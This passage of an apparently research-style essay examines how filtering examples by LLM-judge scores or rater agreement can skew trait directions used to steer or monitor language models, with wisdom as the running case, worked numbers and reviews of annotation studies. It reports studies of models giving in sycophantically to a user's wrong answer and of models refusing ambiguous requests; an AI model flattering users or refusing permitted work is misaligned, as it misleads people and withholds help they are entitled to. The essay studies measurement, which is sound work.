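Raters seem to agree more when the criteria are narrower. In *Resting state default mode network is associated with wise advising*, a brain-imaging study, two trained raters scored advice on four life dilemmas for humility, flexibility and perspective-taking. Their agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.92, varying by dilemma as well as by criterion. For perspective-taking, it was 0.92 on one dilemma and 0.67 on two others. *Stronger resting-state neural oscillations associated with wiser advising*, a related study,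 used the same three criteria with two strictly trained undergraduates, whose reliability was above 0.82 on each. People can therefore score parts of wisdom fairly consistently after training, but this doesn't show that a judge can score "wisdom" consistently from a one-line definition.

The recipe for trait directions starts by instructing a model to show the trait. Glück and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a similar instruction, to give a wise response, lowered some participants' scores. They do not explain why, but people may have started to imitate a sage instead of thinking about the problem. A model told to be wise might do the same, and its imitations could score highly.

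Researchers disagree about whether a wise saying counts as wisdom. Glück's textbook chapter *Wisdom* contrasts Baltes's view that wisdom can exist in books and proverbs with Ardelt's view that it is inseparable from a person's life story. A bare proverb would probably score low even on Baltes's test, because the criteria reward attention to circumstances and uncertainty. Glück adds that a wise person will listen carefully and suggest more than one approach, and is unlikely to simply tell someone what to do.

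### Typical examples and ideal examples

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A sparrow, for instance, seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does. This is the central idea of prototype theory, in which an especially typical member, such as the sparrow, is called a prototype. People usually think of typical members first and are quicker to confirm that they belong to the category.

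A prototype resembles the average member in many everyday categories, but not in all categories. In *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985), Lawrence Barsalou compared common categories with categories that serve a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet. Similarity to the average member predicted how typical an example seemed in the common categories but not in the goal-based ones. Closeness to an ideal predicted typicality in both, as did how often people thought they had met the example as a member of the category.

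The ideal diet food has no calories. Hardly any food meets this ideal, but the closer a food comes to it, the better an example of diet food it seems. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ad Hoc Categories* notes that an ideal can matter even when no member of the category reaches it, and that later research found that ideals are important in every type of category studied.

Wisdom looks like a category organised around ideals. The Berlin raters score how similar a response is to an ideal one, and a judge that reserves 100 for a strong showing of the trait does something similar. The highest-scoring examples may therefore be unlike most wise responses, just as celery is unlike most of what people eat on a diet. Given Barsalou's result about frequency, a judge that has seen many inspirational quotations labelled as wisdom could also treat that style as typical, even if it rarely helps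 anyone with a decision.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a user asks whether to leave a secure job to care for a sick father, and that a model gives 1,000 wise responses to this and similar questions. They are of three kinds:

- Aphoristic counsel offers a general truth, such as "No one looks back and wishes for more hours at the office."
- Practical advice fits the case. The response might suggest asking for three months' unpaid leave before resigning.
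- Restraint holds back from a verdict. The response might decline to advise until the user has found out what the father wants.

A judge scores all the responses, and a filter keeps those above 80. If the scores within each kind are normally distributed, this is the result:

| Kind | Responses | Judge's mean | Spread | Kept | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aphoristic counsel | 200 | 90 | 5 | 195 | 20% | 55% |
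| Practical advice | 500 | 70 | 15 | 126 | 50% | 36% |
| Restraint | 300 | 55 | 20 | 32 | 30% | 9% |

About 353 responses survive. Aphoristic counsel, which was the smallest group, is now the majority, while restraint has almost disappeared.

How far this turns the trait direction depends on how much the three kinds have in common. Measure each kind's average activations from the same neutral baseline, and suppose that the three resulting vectors are equally long. Let c be the cosine between any two of them: 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles. If the kinds have shares wₖ before filtering and w′ₖ afterwards, the cosine between the unfiltered and filtered directions is

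$$\cos\theta = \frac{(1-c)\sum_k w_k w'_k + c}{\sqrt{\left[(1-c)\sum_k w_k^2 + c\right]\left[(1-c)\sum_k w_k'^2 + c\right]}}$$

The mix affects the direction less when the kinds have more in common. With nothing in common (c = 0), the cosine is 0.77, a turn of about 40 degrees. With c = 0.5, it is 0.93, or about 21 degrees.

Even with a cosine of 0.77, the loss is uneven across the kinds of example. When the kinds have nothing in common, filtering lowers the cosine between the trait direction and restraint's own vector from 0.49 to 0.13. A monitor that used the filtered direction would respond to restraint only a little over a quarter as strongly as before. With c = 0.5, the cosine falls only from 0.78 to 0.64.

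The cut-off matters just as much. A cut-off of 50, the minimum the 50-point rule sets for positive responses, would do little harm even to this badly skewed set.

| Cut-off | Responses kept | Aphoristic share | Cosine with unfiltered direction, c = 0 | Cosine, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 834 | 24% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 70 | 518 | 39% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 80 | 353 | 55% | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 90 | 158 | 63% | 0.68 | 0.90 |

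The filter might still be worth using if it made the direction much more precise, but losing examples can cancel out the benefit of cleaner labels. Precision is proportional to (1 − 2η)²n, where n is the number of examples and η is the share of wrong labels. Suppose that random errors affect 20% of the labels in the full set of 1,000 examples, but only 2% in the 353 left after filtering. The full set is then as precise as 0.6² × 1,000 = 360 perfectly labelled examples, and the filtered set is as precise as 0.96² × 353 ≈ 325.

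The two sets come out nearly equal. The calculation assumes that both give vectors of equal length, but a mix dominated by one kind gives a slightly longer vector. Correcting for this raises the filtered figure to about 340 if c = 0.5, and to 378 if c = 0.

### What would reverse the result

More label noise would favour the filter. On the simple calculation, filtering improves precision once more than about 21% of the original labels are wrong. With 30% wrong, the full set is only as precise as 160 correctly labelled examples, half as many as for the filtered set. The filter would still turn the direction, so the gain in precision has to outweigh the turn. In a space with thousands of dimensions, chance error is almost always nearly perpendicular to the true direction. To turn the unfiltered direction by 40 degrees, the error would have to be about 0.8 times as long as the true direction,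 or 0.4 times for 21 degrees. Errors that large are plausible with a few dozen responses but much less so with 1,000.

The case for filtering would also be stronger if the low-scoring responses were mostly mistakes. Some responses that decline to advise are wise, but others dodge the question. Suppose that 200 of the 300 restrained responses were evasions. They would make up 20% of the unfiltered set and pull the trait direction towards evasiveness, and collecting more data would not correct this. If evasions scored like the other restrained responses, the filter would reduce their share to 6%. This seems the most serious argument for filtering examples of a trait like wisdom, and checking whether it applies would require reading a sample of the discarded responses.

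A different judge might score the three kinds differently. If its scores had the same mean and spread for all three, the filter would leave their shares unchanged. A judge with instructions based on the Berlin criteria might instead score restraint higher than aphorisms. Swapping the means and spreads of those two kinds in the example would raise restraint from 30% to 67% of the surviving responses. With c = 0, the cosine would be 0.79, so the direction would turn almost as far as before, but towards restraint.

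The unfiltered mix may not be the right standard either, because its shares of 20%, 50% and 30% reflect what the model happened to write, and a team might reasonably want each kind to count equally. In this example, the unfiltered direction is still closer to the equally weighted one, with a cosine of 0.94 against 0.87 for the filtered direction (both with c = 0). If the model had written mostly practical advice, a filter that favoured the rarer kinds could have brought the direction closer to equal weighting.

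### When the prototype is the right target

Someone might still prefer the filtered direction if they need an effect that readers will recognise at once, such as a novelist who wants a model to speak like a sage, or a researcher who wants to demonstrate that steering works at all. Prototypes suit this purpose because people identify them quickly. A direction that mixes aphorisms, practical suggestions and refusals to advise might produce a vague change that readers would not recognise as wisdom.

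High scorers may also be the most complete examples, not just the most stereotyped ones. In the study by Rudnev and colleagues, participants gave the highest wisdom ratings only to people they saw as both reflective and socio-emotionally aware. Glück and Weststrate likewise hold that neither knowledge nor empathy is enough alone. If a judge gave a score of 95 only to responses that combined several virtues, a high cut-off would keep the responses that covered the trait best and so broaden the direction.

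Whether it would do so depends on what the judge rewards, which a high average score after steering cannot show. If the same judge selects the examples and scores the steered responses, a bias toward aphorisms will raise the scores at both stages. A better check is to sort some of the responses that passed the filter by kind and see whether the top scores went to those that combine virtues or to polished sayings.

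The defence is also weaker for wisdom than for birds, because Weststrate and colleagues found three clusters of wisdom exemplars. A direction built from aphorisms may capture the sage well but barely capture the shrewd problem-solver. That is fine for the novelist, but it is a poor choice for an assistant helping someone decide whether to leave a job, and worse for a monitor meant to recognise good advice in any form.

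## What raters and model judges agree on

An agreement filter rests on the assumption that a verdict shared by several judges or raters is probably correct. Three studies from 2026, in which people and model judges scored the same responses, help show when this assumption holds and which responses the filter would remove.

### Some traits produce much more agreement than others

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared how models describe themselves with how they behave. Each of the 25 models answered 20 ordinary user requests five times, for a total of 2,500 responses. Three model judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored the responses for five traits, but none scored models from its own company. People also scored 300 of the responses, with about three ratings each.

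| Trait | Typical behaviour | Reliability of people's average rating | Correlation between judges | Agreement of people with judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Boldness | Gives original, confident opinions | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
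| Deference | Stays in scope and withholds judgement | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

The columns use different statistics, so comparing traits within a column is safer than comparing across a row. The plain correlation between people's and judges' ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Readers can point to a refusal in the text, but they judge deference by what they think the model should have volunteered. An agreement filter would therefore discard many more responses for deference than for guardedness, and wisdom seems closer to deference in this respect.

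Even these figures may be too high for ordinary responses. Contreras divided the responses into thirds by the judges' scores and drew the 300 from all three groups. Contreras warns that this widened the range of scores. A wider range inflates the correlation, as in an extreme groups design.

Sampling by thirds raises the correlation when scores bunch together. Suppose that 80% of responses score 1 for guardedness, 10% score 3 and 10% score 5, and that people's ratings correlate with these scores at 0.50. In a sample with equal numbers of 1s, 3s and 5s, the correlation rises to 0.59, even though no rating has changed. If each group held a third of the responses, equal sampling would not change the spread of scores, so the effect in this study may be small.

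Low agreement could mean that people and judges understand a trait differently, or only that their ratings are noisy. Noise limits the correlation between two sets of ratings to

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{\text{people}} \times r_{\text{judges}}}$$

where each term under the root is the reliability of one set. With three judges per response, Contreras's figures give a limit of about 0.63 for guardedness and 0.34 for deference. The observed 0.60 for guardedness is nearly as high as it could be, while the 0.14 for deference is less than half its limit. People and judges therefore seem to mean the same thing by guardedness but partly different things by deference. These are rough estimates, and the same calculation for responsiveness gives a limit slightly below the agreement that Contreras measured.

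Judges can also agree because they all rely on a surface feature. Across the 25 models, the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Contreras interprets this as a bias towards length, but much of the gap may come from noise in people's ratings, since correcting for their low reliability raises the 0.44 to about 0.79. The responses that all judges rate as verbose will still mostly be long. A short reply padded with disclaimers also fits the definition of verbosity, but it is less likely to pass the filter.

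### The case for trusting agreement

The best evidence for an agreement filter comes from *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026). The study asked eight models a range of questions, then had a scripted user push a particular answer for three turns. If a question had a correct answer, the user pushed a wrong one. If it was a personal choice, the user pushed one of two reasonable options, such as a warm bath rather than a slow walk. Two model judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled whether each reply adopted the user's answer, and the main analysis used only the replies they agreed on.

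Three people then labelled a sample without seeing the judges' verdicts. In 118 of the 120 cases where the judges had agreed, most of the people chose the same label as the judges. Both exceptions were replies about personal choices that said something like "it is your call, go ahead", which could be read as permission or as a recommendation.

The sample also included 60 replies on which the judges had disagreed. The raters agreed with Claude Opus 5 on 29 of them, with GPT-5.6 Sol on 27, and with neither on four. They also agreed less with one another on these replies, with a κ of 0.46 compared with 0.79 over all 180.

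The statistic κ (kappa) measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected if raters used each label as often as they do but assigned it at random. Suppose two raters each call half of a set of replies sycophantic. They would agree on 50% by chance, so if they agree on 75%, κ is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

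The even split of 29 to 27 suggests that neither judge was responsible for most of the errors. It doesn't by itself show that the disputed replies were ambiguous, because two judges making equal numbers of obvious mistakes would produce the same split. The fall in κ is better evidence of ambiguity, since people should have agreed about clear but mislabelled replies as readily as about the others. But a κ of 0.46 is still well above chance, so the disputed set probably contains both ambiguous replies and plain errors.

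The filter also removed some kinds of conversation much more often than others. These are the figures for four kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Conversations | Removed because judges disagreed | Rate at which models gave in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 6,448 | 7 (0.1%) | 1.3% |
| Quantities nobody knows | 2,600 | 224 (8.6%) | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 2,080 | 202 (9.7%) | 13.1% |
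| Personal choices | 2,600 | 476 (18.3%) | 77.0% |

The losses were greatest where sycophancy was most common, but they hardly changed the overall mix. Personal choices made up 13.7% of the conversations in the main comparison before the filter and 11.8% afterwards. The rate of giving in also changed little, by at most 2.1 percentage points for any family of questions, when Yang and colleagues restored the disputed final replies using the human verdicts as a guide.

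The filter may do more harm within a single kind of reply. The judges differed systematically only in where they drew the line between supporting a personal choice and endorsing it, so many of the discarded replies about personal choices were probably mild encouragement. A sycophancy direction built from the remaining replies could detect outright endorsement well but mild encouragement poorly.

The judges and the people also worked from the same detailed rubric. Under it, for example, ranking the user's option above the alternative counts as adopting that option, and praise, apology and tone never decide the label. The match on 118 of 120 replies shows that the judges applied these rules much as people did. The rules may still not cover everything people would call sycophantic, since a reply full of flattery counts only if it also adopts the user's answer.

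### Reliable ratings that may not be valid

An agreement filter checks only whether ratings are reliable, meaning that separate attempts to rate the same thing agree. It doesn't check whether they are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high, for example, is reliable but not valid.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) concluded that its model judges were reliable but not valid. GPT-5.4 assessed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three model judges then scored how thoroughly each assessment covered four legal steps, using the court's own reasoning as the standard. Agreement among the model judges was 0.41 on Krippendorff's α, which is related to κ but counts near misses on a scale as partial agreement.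 Agreement among the students was only 0.09, and each model judge's scores correlated with the students' average at between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues infer that the model judges were following a pattern shared by models rather than human judgement.

The students' low α is partly a product of the statistic, because most of their scores were near the top of the scale. The same problem is easier to see in their yes-or-no answers about whether each step was present. Pairs of students gave the same answer 97% of the time, yet κ was 0.14. They marked a step as absent in only about 13 of 720 ratings, so two ratings picked at random would match 96.5% of the time, which leaves almost no room for agreement above chance. A team should therefore check how balanced the labels are before concluding from a low κ that a trait is vague.

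Noise in the students' scores also weakens the claim about a shared model pattern. If α is a fair guide to reliability, one judge's scores can correlate with the average of three students' scores at no more than about 0.31. The observed correlations are close to that limit, so the judges could be responding to much the same qualities as the students. The Indian-language study by Mukherjee and colleagues is more persuasive evidence of a shared model pattern, because the correlation between people and judges there fell well short of its limit of about 0.36.

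The evidence is stronger where researchers have reference answers and can count shared mistakes directly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

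$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where n is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. By this formula, the three judges were worth 1.4. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help, since their errors were about as similar as those of three Gemini models. The errors of leading models and small open models were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, so mixing the two kinds gave more independent evidence. It did not always give better verdicts, because the small models were much less accurate.

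*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same problem in a larger panel. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 items, Kohli treated the majority label from 100 people as correct. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

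A unanimity filter would still have removed many errors, because the majority verdict was wrong on 36.9% of the items that divided the judges. But the remaining errors are less likely to be random. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and about half of their mistakes on these items came from marking a contradiction where people did not. Errors with a pattern like this can change where a trait direction points, rather than only shortening it as random errors do.

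A judge built differently may still show the same pattern. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all of a specialised decision model's confident errors. Possible causes include similar training, overly literal reading and a reluctance to award top scores, but the researchers could not determine which were responsible.

For a trait like wisdom, judges might share a bias toward polished style. Suppose a judge has labelled 100 responses as wise, but only 90 are wise, all plainly worded, and the other 10 are polished but empty. A team then asks more judges to confirm the labels. Each confirms 70% of the plain responses and 95% of the polished ones, and apart from this shared bias they decide independently.

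| Further judges who must all agree | Plain responses kept | Polished responses kept | Polished share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 63 | 9.5 | 13% |
| 3 | 31 | 8.6 | 22% |
| 9 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 63% |

Every additional judge makes the set worse, even though unanimous approval from nine judges sounds more convincing than approval from one.

A bias that the judges share may not show up in their votes. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers so that judges with a shared bias failed together. The measured correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority verdicts had become less reliable. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted labels, and their own methods needed about 100. A team building a trait direction could ask people to score about 100 responses,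 including some that every judge had approved.

### Disagreement as information

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that disagreement between people is often informative and that researchers should preserve it, whereas so far we have treated disputed examples mainly as a drawback of using imperfect judges. Plank uses "human label variation" for differences between plausible labels, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. In one example, a person asked whether everything is OK answers, "I'm just mad at my agent," which careful readers could take as a yes or a no.

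On this view, keeping only examples with agreed labels misrepresents the concept, because a text may not have a single correct label. Plank also objects that filtering wastes data and cites evidence that it can make trained classifiers worse.

The objection matters for wisdom because Glück and Bluck described two conceptions of it, and only one includes compassion. If a response is compassionate but not especially insightful, readers who hold one conception will disagree about it with readers who hold the other, even if all of them read it carefully. An agreement filter would remove such responses and keep only what the two conceptions share. That may be what a team wants, but it is a narrower trait than either conception.

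How often disagreement is legitimate depends on the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between model responses. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. A filter that dropped every disputed example from these datasets would therefore remove at least three legitimate disagreements for each error. Errors would presumably account for a much larger share of disagreements about simple facts.

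Other papers take a middle position. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates disagreement about which label is correct from inconsistency in how people express their beliefs. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) likewise does not assume in advance that all variation is signal or all of it is noise.

Asking annotators for reasons is one way to separate labeling errors from real variation. *EVADE* (2025) builds on a dataset for which annotators explained their labels and then judged, in a second round, whether each explanation supported its label. A label without a valid explanation counts as an error. When different labels for the same item each have a valid explanation, the disagreement counts as real variation. *EVADE* tests whether language models can do this work. A team building a trait direction could use the method to discard careless verdicts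 and keep responses that people dispute for good reasons. Using models is risky because they can produce a plausible reason for almost any verdict, and a checker with the same biases might accept it.

Plank's argument is about disagreement between people, and disagreement between model judges is a poor substitute for it. In Kohli's data, how much the judges differed on an item correlated at only 0.30 with how much the 100 people differed. Yang and colleagues found that people were less consistent on replies that the judges disagreed about, so disagreement between judges is some evidence of ambiguity. But all the judges can also agree on a response that people disagree about. A team that wants its direction to cover contested forms of wisdom therefore needs several people to rate some of the responses, including some that the judges agree on.

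## Classifiers trained with and without disputed examples

Researchers have tested whether disputed examples help or harm by training the same classifier on different parts of one dataset. A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories, such as offensive and inoffensive tweets. Most of these experiments used models now several generations old, and none built a trait direction in a language model. They are still useful because several measured the effects of filtering separately for clear and difficult test items.

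### Offensive tweets

In the mid-2010s, the evidence mostly favoured removing disputed examples. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which dropping low-agreement examples improved classifiers on four of five tasks, and a 2014 study in which training on hard cases made a classifier worse at easy ones. They suspected that offensive language was different, because people can disagree about it without anyone making a mistake.

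Five American crowdworkers labelled each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter as offensive or not. The team put a tweet with a known answer in every batch to exclude careless workers. All five workers agreed on 42% of the tweets, four agreed on 29%, and the rest split three to two. The team drew 900 training tweets from each level of agreement, half of them offensive, and used them to train BERT, a small language model. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed offensive tweets and false alarms.

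| Training tweets | Number | All test tweets | Unanimous test tweets | Four-to-one test tweets | Three-to-two test tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 900 | 0.746 | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| Four to one | 900 | 0.734 | – | – | – |
| Three to two | 900 | 0.639 | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |
| Unanimous and four to one | 1,800 | 0.755 | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |
| Unanimous and three to two | 1,800 | 0.723 | – | – | – |
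| All levels | 2,700 | 0.745 | – | – | – |

Training on clear and mildly disputed tweets together gave the best score, but that set was twice as large as the unanimous one, and its lead was only 0.009. The lead disappeared when the team first trained BERT on a large existing collection of abusive tweets. The unanimous set then scored 0.757 and the combined set 0.756. The mildly disputed tweets probably helped only because they added data. Adding 900 three-to-two tweets to the unanimous set lowered the score from 0.746 to 0.723, even though it doubled the amount of data.

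Yet the majority labels on those tweets carried some information. When Leonardelli and colleagues replaced them with random labels, the score of a classifier trained only on those tweets fell from 0.639 to 0.505, about chance.

No training set gave good results on the three-to-two test tweets, partly because their labels are unstable. If 60% of all possible raters would call a tweet offensive, a panel of five would reach that verdict only 68% of the time, so even a classifier that always predicted the majority view would match only about 68% of the labels on such tweets. With training sets of equal size, the classifier trained on three-to-two tweets scored slightly higher on the three-to-two test tweets than the one trained on unanimous tweets (0.567 against 0.552), but it scored 0.185 lower on unanimous test tweets.

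The disputed tweets also differed in kind from the others. Many needed more context or expressed anger at nobody in particular, and rhetorical questions were very frequent among them. A filter that required annotators to agree would therefore remove a large share of the rhetorical questions, some of which are offensive. The overall score could still rise, because errors on rhetorical questions would barely affect it if the test set were mostly other kinds of tweet.

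### Tissue images and pedestrians

Experiments on images show more clearly how much a team can filter before performance drops. For *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis*, Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues (2021) had seven pathologists classify 3,152 images of colon growths as benign or precancerous. The task is difficult, and pairs of pathologists agreed on only 72.9% of the images on average. The team trained a small image network on the majority labels and measured performance as the chance that a random precancerous image scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing would give 50%.

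| Training images | Score on all test images | Spread over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous only | 79.9% | 0.8 |
| One dissenter only | 83.1% | 0.6 |
| At most one dissenter | 84.6% | 0.8 |
| At most two dissenters | 85.1% | 0.8 |
| All images | 84.5% | 1.1 |

Dropping the images on which the pathologists split four to three, about 17% of the total, raised the score by 0.6 points. That is less than the spread between runs, so it is safest to assume these images made no difference. Keeping only the unanimous images lowered the score by nearly five points.

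The unanimous set's small size may not fully explain the loss, because the classifier trained on images with one dissenter scored 3.2 points higher with slightly fewer images. The agreement rates that Wei and colleagues report imply that about 34% of the images were unanimous and about 31% had one dissenter. If the training images had the same mix, the two sets contained roughly 740 and 680 images. In another of their experiments, a classifier trained on 800 random images scored 79.3%, so the unanimous images were about as useful as a random sample of similar size, while images with one dissenter were more useful.

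A study of pedestrian detection for self-driving cars identified a kind of example that its filter removed. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, measured how ambiguous a figure in a street scene was from people's answers when asked whether it was a human being. They could say yes, no or that they couldn't tell. The ambiguity of a figure is

$$\alpha = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n_?}{n}\right)\cdot 2\left|\frac{n_{\text{yes}}}{n_{\text{yes}}+n_{\text{no}}} - \frac{1}{2}\right|$$

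where n is the number of answers and n_? is the number of people who couldn't tell. If nobody gives a definite answer, α is set to 1. With six yeses, two noes and two people unable to tell, α is 0.6. If one of the yeses becomes a no, α rises to 0.8. The published data had only one label per figure, so the team used a model to estimate how a group of people would have answered.

Schwirten and colleagues retrained a leading person detector without the figures that had an ambiguity of 0.65 or more. It gave fewer false alarms but missed slightly more people, a net improvement on most test sets. However, it got worse at finding people who were 40 to 80% hidden, because they were more often ambiguous and the filter had removed a disproportionate number of them.

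This is the same process as in the politeness example, where the filter removed the tactful replies. The loss matters here because a driver particularly needs help with a person stepping out from behind a parked van. The team found the problem because its benchmark already scored hidden people separately. No standard benchmark scores tactful politeness or wise restraint separately, so a team building a trait direction would have to sort its own test examples by kind.

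### Examples that a model finds ambiguous

In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) used the classifier's behaviour during training, rather than disagreement between people, to find difficult examples. After each pass through the data, they recorded the probability the classifier gave to each example's correct label. For each example, they then calculated the average of these probabilities and how much they varied between passes.

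An example with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97 over three passes is easy to learn. One with 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08 is hard to learn and may be mislabeled. One with 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 is ambiguous to the model. The team trained new classifiers, each on a third of the data chosen in a different way. The main dataset, WinoGrande, consists of sentences with a gap that the reader fills using common sense. The right-hand column gives results on an older test of the same skill by other researchers.

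| Training examples | Accuracy, same source | Accuracy, different source |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest average probability | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Third with the lowest average probability | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Third with the most variable probability | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Classifiers trained on the easiest third of the examples did worse on both tests than those trained on a random third. Classifiers trained on the most ambiguous third beat those trained on the whole dataset on the test from a different source, and the same was true for three other datasets. *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, a 2022 follow-up, had similar results. Training on ambiguous examples gave excellent performance on data from elsewhere, while training on easy examples gave near-perfect performance on data from the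 same source.

These results seem to contradict the experiment on tweets, where the most disputed examples were the worst training data, but the two studies measured different things. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared their measures with the votes of five human annotators on another dataset. Annotators tended to agree on examples with a high average probability, but once that average was known, the variability did little to help predict agreement. Training on the easiest third is therefore fairly similar to using an agreement filter, and it did badly. Training on the most ambiguous third, though, is not the same as training on examples people disagree about.

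The examples with the lowest average probability included both useful hard cases and errors. When two of the researchers relabelled a sample from WinoGrande, 67% of the examples that their method had flagged as likely errors were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% of the others. A filter that removes hard examples will remove many mistakes, along with some of the most informative data.

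In *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) tested two ways of removing only the likely errors. Their version of Dataset Cartography dropped examples whose labels had a low average probability. The other method, Confident Learning, trained a model on three quarters of the data and used it to predict labels for the remaining quarter, repeating this until every example had a prediction. It then dropped examples for which the model was unusually sure of a different label. The team applied both methods to three collections of Russian text and, as a control, removed the same number of examples at random.

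| Task | Training examples | Method | Removed | F1 compared with no filter | F1 compared with random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in forum posts | 49,123 | Confident Learning | 3.7% | −0.003 | −0.001 |
| | | Dataset Cartography | 9.3% | −0.009 | +0.002 |
| Whether a sentence is acceptable Russian | 8,524 | Confident Learning | 18.4% | −0.037 | +0.017 |
| | | Dataset Cartography | 14.5% | −0.020 | +0.014 |
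| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,337 | Confident Learning | 35.5% | +0.013 | +0.135 |
| | | Dataset Cartography | 11.0% | 0.000 | +0.059 |

Only one of the six filtered sets beat the full data. Shevchenko and Bruches attribute this gain to the dataset being small and having many wrong labels. But the test set for that task has only about 290 items, so the gain of 0.013 amounts to about four items, and they ran each experiment only once. The advantage over random removal is much larger, which suggests that the methods do find examples that are less useful than average, though on the other tasks even those examples were mostly worth keeping.

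The 35.5% of examples that Confident Learning removed may overstate how many were mislabelled. A model that scores 0.64 on the task gets roughly a third of the items wrong, so many of the removed examples may have been correctly labelled but too hard for the model. Nobody checked them by hand. On the acceptability task, 82% of the removed examples were unacceptable sentences, the smaller class. Losing so much of that class may partly explain why the score fell.

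### Easy training data for hard questions

The best evidence in favour of clear-cut examples comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), which studies how to train a model to answer questions too hard for people to label reliably. One option is to train it on easy questions and hope that it generalises. To test this, the paper compares three versions of a model on hard questions: one trained on easy questions, one trained on hard questions, and one with no training examples.

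$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

Across four sets of questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge, easy examples in the prompt usually improved Llama 2 70B's accuracy on hard questions by 70% to 100% as much as hard examples did. For instance, if accuracy on hard questions were 50% without examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples would give 80% of the improvement. The result held for six ways of defining difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps.

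Some of these estimates are very uncertain. For school science questions sorted by grade, the figure was 96%, give or take 10 points. For college science questions it was 97%, give or take 59 points, and for trivia questions that combine several facts it was 72%, give or take 93 points. The last two ranges are wide because there were few hard questions to test on and the gap between trained and untrained models was small.

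Results also worsened as the difference in difficulty increased. On college science questions, examples from eighth-grade tests recovered 74% of the gap, while examples from third-grade tests recovered 57%.

Hase and colleagues also trained linear probes, the closest of their methods to a trait direction. Each probe used the model's activations to score the possible answers and selected the highest-scoring one. The team compared probes trained at the same total labeling cost, assuming that hard questions cost twice as much to label. More often than not, probes trained on the larger set of easy questions did better on hard questions than probes trained on the smaller set of hard ones. However, recovery was consistently high only with prompting and light fine-tuning, so the evidence is weaker for probes, the method most relevant to trait directions.

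The bigger difficulty with applying the result to wisdom is that "easy" means something different there. Easy and hard science questions have correct answers in the same sense. Hase and colleagues suggest that a few examples of either kind draw out knowledge the model already has, perhaps through a general representation of truth that does not depend on difficulty. A wisdom direction built from obvious examples would generalise in the same way only if aphorisms, practical advice and restraint had a lot in common in the model's activations, and they may not.

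The easy questions were probably also more varied than the examples an extremity filter keeps. The measures of difficulty correlated only weakly with each other, so questions from low school grades would still include some with long texts or demanding reasoning. By contrast, a judge may give a response a lower wisdom score for any feature that makes it less typical, so filtering on that score would remove several kinds of variety at once.

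### Typical and atypical images

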